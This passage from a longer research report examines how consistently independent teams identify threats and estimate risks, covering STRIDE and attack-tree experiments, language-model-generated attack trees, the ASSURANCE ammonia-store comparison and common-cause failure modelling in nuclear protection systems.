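On average, a team found 21 of these threats, overlooked 39, and reported 5 that were wrong. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time they spent writing them up. On average, 19 per cent of a team's reported threats were wrong, and the team overlooked 64 per cent of the reference list. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the platform that had authentication and access controls. They spent almost three times as long, but 24 per cent of their reported threats were wrong and they overlooked 69 per cent of the list.

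The teams' results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis, or 96 per cent, and another found 63 per cent. The other eight found between 13 and 37 per cent, so a typical team found about a quarter. The most successful team drew the smallest diagram, with only seven elements, but across all ten teams the researchers found no link between the number of correct threats and either diagram size or hours spent.

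The paper compares each team with the reference list, not with the other teams. As a rough estimate, two teams that each found 15 of 60 threats at random would share about four of some 26 distinct threats, or 14 per cent. That is the same as the strictest figure for the two warfarin groups. Real teams presumably share more, because some threats are easier to think of than others. But when the researchers looked at denial of service and information disclosure, the two categories with the most omissions, they found no threats that the teams kept missing. The teams seemed to be overwhelmed by the number of threats and to have missed different ones. In the antibiotic study, by contrast, both teams overlooked omitted doses.

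The reference list also limits how well these figures measure completeness. The experts accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly corresponded to a leaf in the catalogue, so they would have marked a real attack as wrong if the catalogue lacked it. The 64 per cent is therefore the share of the catalogue's contents that teams missed, and it excludes any attacks they missed that were also absent from the catalogue.

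### Two versions of STRIDE

Analysts can apply STRIDE to each element or to each interaction between elements, such as a sensor sending data to a control unit. Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in 2018 in an experiment with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). Nearly all the students worked in pairs, and they had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system.

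| | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, 2018 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Correct threats per hour, replication | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct, 2018 | 62% | 58% |
| Share of reported threats that were correct, replication | 40% | 43% |

The element version came out slightly ahead in 2018 and slightly behind in the replication, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the versions were equivalent, and couldn't show that they were. Teams with the same instructions varied too much for an experiment with 22 teams to detect a small difference between the versions. In the replication, teams averaged 5.3 correct threats with one version and 5.9 with the other, but with each version at least one team found none and another found ten.

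Some of the variation had little to do with security. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if the idea was sound. One team had 63 wrong entries, and they concluded that the team had not understood the task.

They didn't measure how many threats the teams overlooked. Tuma and Scandariato did, but later papers contain conflicting accounts of the result. Mbaka and Tuma write that the two versions differed significantly in the share of threats found, while Tuma and other colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no significant difference.

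### Two teams of experts

The most direct evidence on professionals comes from *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), in which Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed two teams of industry experts analysing a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Each team had a facilitator, security expertise and someone who knew the system well. One team of three used standard STRIDE. The other, with three experts and a trainee, used eSTRIDE, a version in which analysts first identify the most valuable assets and then look only for threats to those. The teams had six hours, spread over two days.

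The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13. Both teams found 6 of the same threats, which is 32 per cent of the 19 distinct threats. This overlap is higher than in the hospital studies, but each team still missed about a third of the 19.

The two teams agreed more about high-priority threats than about the rest. The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, and the STRIDE team found four of these and no other high-priority ones. Only two of the 11 medium- or low-priority threats were found by both teams. A company that had hired only the STRIDE team would still have missed half of the known high-priority threats.

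The recordings and written reports show why some of the lists differed. Six threats appeared only on the STRIDE team's list. The eSTRIDE team had skipped three of them because its method required it, and had considered the location of the other three but judged an attack there infeasible. The STRIDE team had also looked at places where the eSTRIDE team found high-priority threats, and had written comments such as "Repudiation is not a problem." So analysts can leave a threat off a list because they considered it and wrongly dismissed it, and a more thorough search of the diagram wouldn't fix that.

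The researchers classed none of either team's threats as wrong, but they found 15 of the STRIDE team's too vague to assess, such as "The phone can be hacked", which didn't explain how. If we count these as wrong, only 12 of the team's 27 entries were correct, or 44 per cent, which is close to the students' results in the replication. One of the vague entries referred to a high-priority threat that the eSTRIDE team had described properly, so whether two experts agree can depend on how much detail a reader demands.

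The evidence on experts is very thin. This comparison has only two lists, and the teams used different methods, so it can't separate the effect of the people from that of the method. Some of the researchers had also invented eSTRIDE, helped to choose the teams and assessed the results. Nobody estimated how many threats both teams had missed. Above all, none of these STRIDE experiments had several expert teams work independently, with the same method, on one large system. A scheme for verifying an international agreement would be such a system, and it is an open question how far experts' lists of attacks on it would agree.

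### Attack trees, misuse cases and a manual

There are fewer experiments on attack trees. Two compared them with *misuse cases*, in which analysts take descriptions of how people normally use a system and work out how someone could abuse each function. Opdahl and Sindre ran the first with 63 students. According to a summary by Scandariato and colleagues, the students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but nobody assessed whether the threats were correct or relevant. Karpati and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with practitioners. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), the practitioners also found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

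Even if attack trees help people list more threats, these counts show little about agreement. Two students who list ten threats each may have all ten in common or none. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean better coverage either, since five ways of stealing a key may all belong to one attack class.

Sonderen's master's thesis, *A Manual for Attack Trees* (2019), looked more directly at differences between people's trees. He thought that trees vary a great deal because their makers rely on personal experience and principles. To find common practice, he analysed 60 published trees, then wrote a manual for building trees in layers. The layers start with the attacker's goal and sub-goals, continue with types of attack and particular attacks, and end with the steps for carrying them out. He also suggested ways to split a node, for example by component, or into force, technical exploits and social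 engineering (tricking people into helping).

In his first test, 12 people who knew a university sports building had 20 minutes to draw an attack tree for stealing a fridge from its kitchen. Six had the full manual, and six had a basic one that only explained what an attack tree is. The trees made with the full manual had about twice as many nodes on average. But the quality of the trees varied widely even among people with the same manual, and some of those with the full manual ignored its structure entirely.

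Sonderen revised the manual and tested it on 22 more people, who each drew one tree with the basic manual and then another with the full one. The second trees had 61 per cent more nodes, and reviewers preferred them by 96 votes to 28. He also observed that trees made with the new manual "varied less".

This is only an observation, because he didn't measure the variation. The participants also had different targets. Some planned to disable a server in a student house, some to steal laptops from an office, and others chose their own target. The sizes are also hard to compare, because everyone used the full manual second, after practising with the basic one. People who have just spent time thinking about how to steal a laptop will probably have more ideas the next time, though Sonderen expected the practice to make almost no difference. A manual that requires several layers will also produce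 more nodes even if the attacks are the same.

The first version of his manual included an example tree, which he removed after participants complained that it steered them too strongly in one direction. In the second test, participants asked for an example, and those from business administration and management often drew something closer to a process chart. An example helps people produce trees of the same form, but it may also lead them all to think of similar attacks and overlook the rest, so a manual could make trees more alike without making them more complete.

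### Measuring the distance between trees

To find out whether a manual reduces variation, researchers would need a way to measure how different two trees are. They can't just compare the drawings because, as Gadyatskaya and colleagues point out, correct trees with the same attacks can differ in both labels and shape.

A common measure is *tree edit distance*, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, deletes or relabels a node. The usual method treats two labels as the same only if they are identical, which doesn't work for trees by different people. *Attack Tree Distance* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), an incomplete draft, therefore compares labels by meaning. A language model converts each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two labels count as the same if the similarity of their embeddings is above a chosen threshold.

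"Obtain personal data" and "gather private info" mean almost the same thing, but on a scale from 0 to 1 their similarity is only 0.12 when compared by letters, and 0.55 when compared by meaning. "Obtain personal data" and "obtain personnel" score 0.59 by letters and 0.45 by meaning. So only the comparison by meaning correctly rates the first pair as more similar.

The threshold is harder to get right. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, their own examples come out as follows:

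| First label | Second label | Similarity by meaning | Counts as the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| door open | open door | 0.99 | Yes |
| break open safe | break open door | 0.79 | Yes |
| obtain personal data | gather private info | 0.55 | No |
| obtain personal data | obtain personnel | 0.45 | No |

The second and third results are mistakes. Breaking open a safe and breaking open a door are different steps, and a burglar may need both. "Personal data" and "private information" mean the same thing. No threshold can correct both mistakes, because the pair that should match has a lower similarity than the pair that shouldn't. Potts and colleagues had to decide what counts as a match when they compared the warfarin lists. The program also depends on such a decision, but it does apply the same rule every time.

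Tree edit distance also gives odd results for structural changes. Schiele and Gadyatskaya reversed the order of the branches in a seven-node tree, which doesn't change the attacks it describes. The distance was 7, as if every node were different. Swapping an AND with an OR gave a distance of only 1, although it changes what the attacker needs to do.

They also tried a measure based on the attack suites of Mauw and Oostdijk, which compares the attacks in two trees and ignores intermediate nodes. They reject it as unintuitive, partly because adding or renaming an intermediate node gives a distance of zero. That is an advantage for assessing completeness, though, since such a change neither adds nor removes an attack. But even this measure ignores importance. In one of their examples, an extra leaf adds 1 to the distance under every measure they tried, and it would do so whether the leaf was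 a trivial variation or the signing service.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested the measures on trees by 39 bachelor's students, mostly from subjects such as security studies and international relations. The trees were very similar. At thresholds below about 0.7, the average distance was below 0.10 on three of the four measures, where 0 means no difference.

The students had all received the same written scenario, which the researchers had made by describing a published tree branch by branch. They read, for instance, that an attacker can gain credentials "through a malware attack or a social engineering attack". They had to turn this description back into a tree, using all the information and adding nothing. Their trees should therefore have been nearly identical, which made them suitable for testing the measures. The experiment can show whether students read and draw consistently, but it doesn't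 show that people who analyse a system independently produce similar trees, because the students didn't have to think of any attacks.

In a second task, the students did their own research and added at least five nodes. This is closer to free construction, but much of the similarity between the extended trees came from the core that every student started with. To study free construction, researchers would give people a description of a system that includes no attacks, then compare what they came up with.

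### Unstated assumptions

Two competent analysts can also produce different lists because they make different assumptions about the system. The teams in the newspaper study could add assumptions if they wrote them down and could justify them. One team assumed that the platform had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial of service threats. Another assumed that the platform shared its storage with other systems, which added some information disclosure threats. The experts accepted both assumptions and adjusted the reference list for each team, so neither lost marks for the resulting differences.

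Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined the assumptions that students make in STRIDE threat modelling exercises. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, report that most of these assumptions were used to justify including or excluding a threat, and that 78 per cent referred directly to security. They add that assumptions are often implicit and can become invalid as a project develops.

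The experts at the vehicle company used assumptions in the same way, to justify some threats and discard others. The eSTRIDE team wrote its assumptions down early and read them aloud when it used them. The STRIDE team never recorded some of the assumptions it agreed on, so a later reader of its list who finds no threat at some point in the system can't tell whether the team failed to think of one or assumed that the point was safe.

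Suppose two teams analyse the three-layer scheme. The first trusts the contractor who runs the signing service, and lists only {*a*, *p*, *i*}. The second assumes that the state could bribe one of the contractor's staff, and also lists {*s*}. If both teams write down their assumptions, the designers can see that the teams disagree about the contractor, and can investigate. If neither does, the designers can see only that one list is shorter. If both teams trust the contractor without writing it down, their lists will agree and nobody will have a reason to check that assumption.

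Something similar happened in the third year of the newspaper study. Before the four teams used STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues asked them to specify how the platform should authenticate its users (establish who they are). All four teams assumed that some form of authentication was in place. They wrote rules about what customers and advertisers could do, but did not explain how the platform would identify them. After the STRIDE analysis they were much more thorough, and often asked how customers could be sure that they were dealing with the real platform. The checklist evidently helped them question something they had all assumed. But the teams had already worked on the problem once, so some of the improvement may be due to a second attempt.

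Assumptions about responsibility can have the same effect. Sonderen tried his manual at a software company that wanted a tree for the theft of its data. An attacker could steal the data from the cloud, from a local device or from the client who owned the application. The company considered the client's systems to be the client's responsibility and knew little about them, so that part of the tree remained a single node. Readers can at least see from the node that the analysis stops there.

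### Trees written by language models

A language model can draft a tree in minutes, so researchers could quickly obtain many analyses of one system and compare them. Recent studies have instead mostly assessed whether a single output looks good or resembles a reference.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, give the clearest figure for overlap with experts. They had a language model draw attack graphs, which are networks of the steps an attacker can take, for five security exercises. Depending on the exercise, 70 to 90 per cent of the nodes corresponded to those in graphs by two professionals the researchers had hired. That is far above the overlap between any of the human teams described so far, but the task was also far easier. The model worked from logs of past hacking sessions, and the graphs had only 6 to 15 nodes. Like the students who turned a written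 scenario into a tree, it was organising information it had been given. The researchers also capped the number of nodes to discourage the model from inventing any, which is sensible for summarising a log but would hinder a search for attacks that nobody has tried.

*SynAT* (2026) presents a system that builds attack trees from online discussions and scores them against reference trees. One score compares the words in nodes at the same position, and another counts the connections and AND or OR gates that would have to change to match the reference. A tree that arranges the same attacks differently could therefore score poorly, and a real attack missing from the reference would count against the system, as it would have against the students in the newspaper study.

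The system in *ThreatForest* has a harder task because it must identify the threats from an application's source code. Its developers tested it on seven applications with a model from September 2025, so newer models may well do better. They had no expert list to compare the results with. Instead, three language models scored each item, and a fourth reviewed the scores and could only confirm or lower them. Human experts could review the scores afterwards, but the published figures come from the models.

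ThreatForest's threat descriptions, trees and suggested remedies averaged between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did worst at linking each attack step to an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, and the raters accepted only 29 per cent of these links. They accepted 63 per cent when the developers gave the whole task to the same model in a single request, so the problem lay in the separate program that ThreatForest used to search the catalogue.

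The raters scored completeness, among other qualities, without an independent list of what should have been included. A rater can notice that a tree lacks an obvious branch, but won't lower the score for a missing attack that neither the rater nor the system would think of. The raters agreed closely, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if they would all miss the same attacks. ThreatForest also produced exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which ranged from a chatbot to a car manufacturing system. It is unlikely that all seven had the same number, so the figure probably reflects how the system works more than how many threats there were to find.

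These studies also provide little evidence of how much the list changes from one run to the next. ThreatForest's developers ran nearly all of its components at temperature 0, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's answers. Repeated runs at that setting would probably be more consistent than analyses by different users with their own settings and instructions. In a 2025 study that *ThreatForest* cites, Bhatia, Singhal and Jha used leading language models to identify threats to real cloud systems, and found that performance depended substantially on the prompting strategy. Two people who analyse the same system with the same model may therefore get different lists because they prompted it differently.

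## How far teams' fault trees and accident frequencies differ for one plant

The experiments with hospital staff and vehicle engineers each compared only two groups of professionals. European safety researchers have run larger comparisons in which seven or more teams of professional risk analysts separately studied the same installation. These analysts also estimate how often each accident will happen, so researchers can compare these estimates as well as the analysts' lists.

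### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The most detailed of these exercises is ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Its coordinators describe the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). Seven teams from six countries, including a national regulator, a university and a consultancy, studied the same real ammonia store, which feeds a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is toxic, and the store can hold 15,000 tonnes in a refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. The ammonia arrives by ship, truck and pipeline.

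Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method for the first step, identifying possible accidents. Some worked backwards from an accident to its causes, some worked forwards from faults in single devices, and others used checklists based on past accidents. Even so, all seven teams identified the most severe accidents.

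That is a much better result than in the vehicle study, where one of two expert teams missed half of the known high-priority threats. The plant was probably easier to analyse. It holds one dangerous substance in a few large containers, so nearly every severe accident is a big leak from a tank, a pipe or a loading arm, and the industry has decades of records of such leaks.

Each team's list also contained some accidents that other lists lacked. The coordinators didn't publish the detailed comparison, so there is no percentage to compare with those from the hospitals. They also had no independent list of accidents, so their comparison would not have revealed any that all seven teams overlooked.

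The teams agreed on which releases mattered for calculating the risk to neighbours, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn that the teams' methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. For example, two teams can both list "the truck's loading arm comes loose" when only one has noticed that a driver might pull away while the arm is still attached. Someone looking for single points of failure needs to know about causes like this.

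### Once in 270 years or once in 7 million

The coordinators had every team assess the same 11 accidents so that they could compare the teams' numbers. Six of the seven teams estimated frequencies, and the seventh didn't use them. Four of the six built fault trees, event trees (which start from a fault and follow what could happen next) or both. The other two took average frequencies from published data and made no allowance for the plant's safety equipment.

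The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a truck to the store. Their estimates of how often it would rupture or disconnect ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year (once in about 7 million years) to 3.7 × 10⁻³ a year (once in about 270 years), a factor of roughly 25,000. They agreed most closely on the rupture of a 4-inch pipe, with estimates from 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of 12.

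Some of the disagreement had very ordinary causes. To estimate how often a pipe will leak, analysts usually multiply its length by a failure rate per metre. For a major leak from the 8-inch pipe that brings ammonia to the store, five of the teams worked as follows:

| Team | Length of pipe | Failures per metre per year | Estimated leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
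| 5 | 50 m above ground, 800 m below | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ above, 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ below | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 1,000 m | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 966 m | 9.85 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10 m | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, plus damage from outside | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Teams 1 and 4 used almost the same failure rate, but their results differ by a factor of 19 because one counted 966 metres of pipe and the other 50. Pipe length doesn't explain every difference. Team 3 counted only 10 metres, a hundredth of team 7's figure, but got the highest frequency. At team 3's failure rate, 10 metres of pipe would leak once in a million years. Nearly all of its estimate came from the chance of external damage to the pipe, such as an impact.

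None of these lengths was necessarily wrong, because the definition of the accident didn't say how much pipe to count. It specified only a break at a particular place, just after the pipe comes above ground. The team that wrote it didn't use frequencies, so it didn't need a length. The teams also differed on how long another pipe, 10 inches wide, was in use. One assumed 8,000 hours a year and another assumed 20.

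The coordinators then asked the teams to repeat their calculations with common inputs, including a length of 10 metres for every pipe, and 8 ships and 10 trucks a year.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Truck loading arm ruptures or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship loading arm ruptures or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
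| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch pipe has a major leak | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe ruptures | 12 | 19 |

The disagreement over the 10-inch pipe almost disappeared. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining spread was generally a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck arm as the exception, but in their own figures the ship arm and the truck tank are also well outside that range. The spread for the truck tank grew because team 5 raised its estimate from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, a change the coordinators don't explain. The spread for the 4-inch pipe also grew slightly, presumably because differences in length had been hiding other differences.

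At least one team must have changed more than the listed inputs in the second round. Team 3 had already used 10 metres for the 8-inch pipe and 8,000 hours of use a year, yet its estimate fell to about a fortieth of its earlier value. It may have reconsidered the damage from outside. So the second round shows that teams' estimates can move closer together after they compare their work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of common inputs.

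Some of the spread may come from simple mistakes. The lowest first-round estimate for the ship arm was team 5's 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The inputs listed for that team are 6 unloadings a year and a failure rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ per unloading, which multiply to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, so someone seems to have dropped a factor of ten.

Two teams took their frequency for a rupture of the refrigerated tank from the same source, but one chose 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the other 1 × 10⁻⁸. The teams also defined such a rupture differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once. Others assumed that the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof would fail.

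### A missing event or a simpler model?

Team 3, which gave the highest estimate for the truck arm, split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange (the rim where two pipes are bolted together) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate.

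Lauridsen and colleagues treat this estimate as exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the second-round estimates for the truck arm would differ by a factor of only 40. But the outlier came from the team that had spelled out more ways for the arm to fail. That team may have guessed too high, or other teams may have used a figure for broken arms that left out trucks driving away, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

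The coordinators had hoped to sort the differences into the three kinds of uncertainty that nuclear engineers distinguish: parameter, model and completeness. They could handle parameter differences by comparing the values that teams had used for the same quantity. To isolate the effect of the models, they would have had to run every model with the same inputs and compare the outputs.

Even two of the teams' models could not be given identical inputs, because their sets of basic events overlapped only in part. For example, Team 3's model needs a frequency for badly connected flanges, but a model that represents the whole accident with one published figure has no input for it. If a model has no entry for badly connected flanges, an outsider can't easily tell whether its makers forgot them, which would be a gap in completeness, or meant the single figure to include them, which would be a choice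 of model.

Lauridsen and colleagues therefore measured only the parameter differences and described the other two kinds in words. They call separating those two "mainly of academic interest", which is fair if the aim is to explain why results differ. But it means that even the most detailed of these exercises produced no figure for how much an analysis left out.

They prefer the term "operational" uncertainty for what comes from the analysts' choices, such as which database to trust, where to draw the boundary of the plant, and how cautious to be. Most of the causes they found for the differences in frequency were choices like these. Scientists lack knowledge about some of the physics, such as how much ammonia evaporates when it spills onto water, but in most cases the knowledge existed and the teams used it differently.

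### Agreement on the ranking

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely. According to the coordinators, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last. Four of the six ranked the ship's loading arm first, and nearly all ranked the 4-inch pipe at or near the top.

The teams' agreement extended beyond the extremes. For eight of the accidents, each of the six teams gave a single frequency in the first round. Ranking these eight by frequency for each team gives a Kendall's W of about 0.7, on a scale from 0 (no agreement on the order) to 1 (complete agreement). The truck arm is again the exception, with ranks from first to sixth.

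One reason is that some teams were consistently more cautious than others. Team 3 gave the highest estimate for 9 of the 11 accidents. If one team's estimates were all ten times higher than another's, the two would disagree about every frequency but still rank the accidents in the same order. The ranking changed somewhat in the second round, when team 5's revised estimate made the truck tank its fourth most likely accident of the 11.

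The seventh team instead counted barriers, the independent things that would all have to go wrong before the accident could happen. Its results almost reversed the other teams' results. It counted four barriers for the ship's arm and called that accident highly improbable, but counted only one or two for the truck's tank. Lauridsen and colleagues object that a count of barriers is not very informative unless someone also judges how good each barrier is.

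The same objection applies to the three-layer scheme. The attack {*a*, *p*, *i*} has three steps, but it isn't hard if the inspectors are easy to fool and the meters are easy to alter. A designer who only counts layers is using the seventh team's method.

A reliable ranking is enough for deciding what to fix first, but deciding whether a plant is safe requires knowing the size of the risk. Town planners, for example, may want to keep new houses out of the area where a resident's risk of dying in an accident at the plant is above 1 in 100,000 a year. One team calculated a radius of 125 metres for this area, averaged over all directions, and another calculated 1,310 metres.

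Disagreement between teams matters less when their estimates are far from the limit. The coordinators had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams' results. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people killed in a single accident ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so every team that did the calculation concluded that the imaginary site was unacceptable.

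### Error ranges narrower than the disagreement

ASSURANCE followed an earlier exercise on an ammonia store, which 11 teams carried out between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the final results of the earlier exercise differed very widely, but that the researchers couldn't trace the sources of the differences in enough detail. According to a project description in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the plan for that exercise was for two teams to run the same risk program, SAFETI, in its fast mode, and for one of them to also run it in a more detailed mode. Comparing the two teams' fast runs would show the effect of the people, and comparing one team's fast and detailed runs would show the effect of the method. ASSURANCE didn't include comparisons like these, so its results mix the two effects.

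The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy had already organised several exercises on the methods behind probabilistic risk assessment. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, summarises four, on systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and sequences of events. Lauridsen and colleagues, citing a 1986 paper by Amendola, say that in the first, on systems reliability, the error ranges the teams calculated for their own results were significantly narrower than the range of the teams' best estimates. Someone who read only one team's report could therefore have underestimated the uncertainty.

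A team first draws its fault tree, chooses its data and decides how much pipe to count. It then calculates an error range by estimating how far the result would move if the failure rates were somewhat higher or lower. The range therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the earlier choices, which account for much of the difference between teams.

The second-round estimates for the 8-inch pipe show how misleading such ranges can be. All the teams were then considering the same 10 metres, but team 3 estimated 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year and team 7 estimated 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. If each had said its figure was right to within a factor of three (an invented figure, for illustration), team 3's range would have run from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and team 7's from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must miss the true frequency, but a client who had hired only one of the teams would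 have had no sign of this.

The highest and lowest ranges would have just touched if each team had allowed for its estimate being wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. For the truck arm in the first round, that factor would have been about 157.

A single team's stated range is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty. The spread between teams is a better guide, but it can be too wide if one very cautious team stretches it. In ASSURANCE, the teams also visited the plant only once and had to send later questions through the coordinators, so Lauridsen and colleagues think that misunderstandings about the plant may have had an unusually large influence. The spread can also be too narrow, since teams that rely on the same databases and overlook the same things will agree on a wrong answer.

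Analysts of a verification scheme would have less data to work from than the ASSURANCE teams had. Pipes and tanks have failed often enough to leave records, and the teams disagreed most where records were lacking and one team had to guess. Nobody has comparable records of states trying to corrupt a signing service. If one team reports that the step *s* would cost between 4 and 6, the designers learn how uncertain that team is about its own inputs. They would learn more from a second team's estimate and from a written list of each team's assumptions, which Lauridsen and colleagues recommend for chemical plants too.

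## How the judgement that layers are independent changes the result

A team should state in its written list of assumptions which parts of a system it treats as independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. In ASSURANCE, much of the disagreement came from matters such as pipe lengths and failure rates, but in a system with several layers of protection, the judgement that the layers are independent can by itself change the result a thousandfold.

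### Shared causes in a fault tree

Analysts can put a common-cause failure into a fault tree in two ways. If they know the cause, they can draw it as a separate event, like the signing service in the corrected tree for the three-layer scheme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), advises them to do this whenever possible. In one of its examples, the Surry nuclear plant in the United States has three backup feedwater pumps, two driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. Analysts realised that steam in the lines could disable all three, so they added this as an event in the tree.

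Nobody can name every shared cause in advance, so analysts also add a catch-all event. They sort components into groups that might fail together, for example because they have the same design, manufacturer, location or maintenance procedures, then replace each component's failure with an OR node. "Pump A fails" becomes "pump A fails on its own, OR something disables both pump A and pump B". They put the same catch-all event under pump B's failure, so if the plant needs at least one of the two pumps, the tree gains a minimal cut set containing only that event. Analysts estimate the event's probability from records of past failures, without identifying the cause in advance.

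A catch-all event makes some allowance for unknown causes, but only within a group. If an analyst puts two components in different groups, no catch-all event covers both, and the calculation treats them as independent unless the tree names a shared cause. The IAEA says analysts generally assume that components of fully different design don't share causes of failure, but warns that such components may contain identical parts. It also notes that most studies up to that time had left out common-cause failures across systems.

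### What a small shared fraction does to two layers

The simplest way to put a number on the catch-all event is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures strikes all its copies at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two layers fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is approximately:

P = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The first term is the chance that the two layers fail separately, and the second is the chance that one cause disables both. Suppose that each layer misses one violation in 100, so Q = 0.01:

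| β | Both fail separately | One cause disables both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000098 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000081 | 0.001 | about 1 in 930 |
| 0.2 | 0.000064 | 0.002 | about 1 in 480 |

The IAEA suggests a β of 0.1 as a cautious general value for nuclear components with little data, and about 0.2 as a reasonable worst case. With β at 0.1, the two layers fail together almost 11 times as often as they would if they were independent.

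Even a β of 0.01 doubles the result. The chance that both layers fail separately is the product of two small numbers, so a rare shared cause can contribute more. The shared-cause and independent terms are about equal when β equals Q, so the more reliable the layers are, the smaller the β at which the independent calculation badly underestimates the chance that both fail.

Adding layers helps little, as with the fourth layer that relied on the signing service. With β at 0.1, three layers would all fail about once in 1,000 times, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

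### Ten teams and one feedwater system

In more elaborate models, a shared cause may disable only some of the copies. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre devoted its second exercise to failures with a shared cause. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams worked on the same problems, based on the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to identify the failures that could share a cause, model them and estimate their probability. The IAEA concludes from this exercise and a similar Scandinavian one that the choice of model is unimportant if analysts use a consistent set of data.

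Teams that start from the same interpreted data have already settled much of what they might have disagreed about. Several components rarely fail together at any one plant, so analysts have to borrow records from other plants and judge whether each event could have happened at theirs. The IAEA calls this judgement very subjective. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), the final report of one participant in the European exercise, warns of two kinds of error when analysts apply data to a system with a different number of copies of a component, and says that these errors make the results extremely pessimistic. *Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis*, a later comparison published by the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, also found that the interpretation of the data matters significantly.

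### Six models of one protection system

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a more recent comparison, called DIGMAP, from 2017 to 2021. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA, and I&C means instrumentation and control.) Six organisations from six countries each modelled the same fictional reactor protection system, a set of computers that monitors a reactor and starts its safety systems when something goes wrong.

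The system has four identical divisions in separate places, and each division contains two subsystems, A and B. The subsystems use the same kinds of hardware and basic software but are responsible for different safety functions. Either subsystem alone can produce the scram signal, which shuts the reactor down. The teams used the same failure rates for single components and the same model of the plant's pumps and valves, so only their models of the computers would differ.

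The teams' first results nevertheless showed what Porthin and colleagues call "extreme variability", because the teams had grouped the components differently. One analyst might put all the processors in one group because they are the same product. Another might separate the processors that read the sensors from those that count the divisions' votes, and a third might group only processors that handle the same signals. Analysts who use narrow groups can assume too much independence, while wide groups can make the result too pessimistic by an amount that is hard to estimate.

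These differences would have hidden everything else the teams wanted to compare, so they agreed on one deliberately cautious set of groups, in which a single cause could disable both subsystems. They also repeated the calculation with the subsystems fully independent. The two versions gave these probabilities that the scram signal fails when the reactor needs it:

| Organisation | Subsystems can share causes | Subsystems fully independent | Reduction |
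|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 2.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.76 × 10⁻⁷ | about 900 times |
| GRS (Germany) | 3.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.64 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2,000 times |
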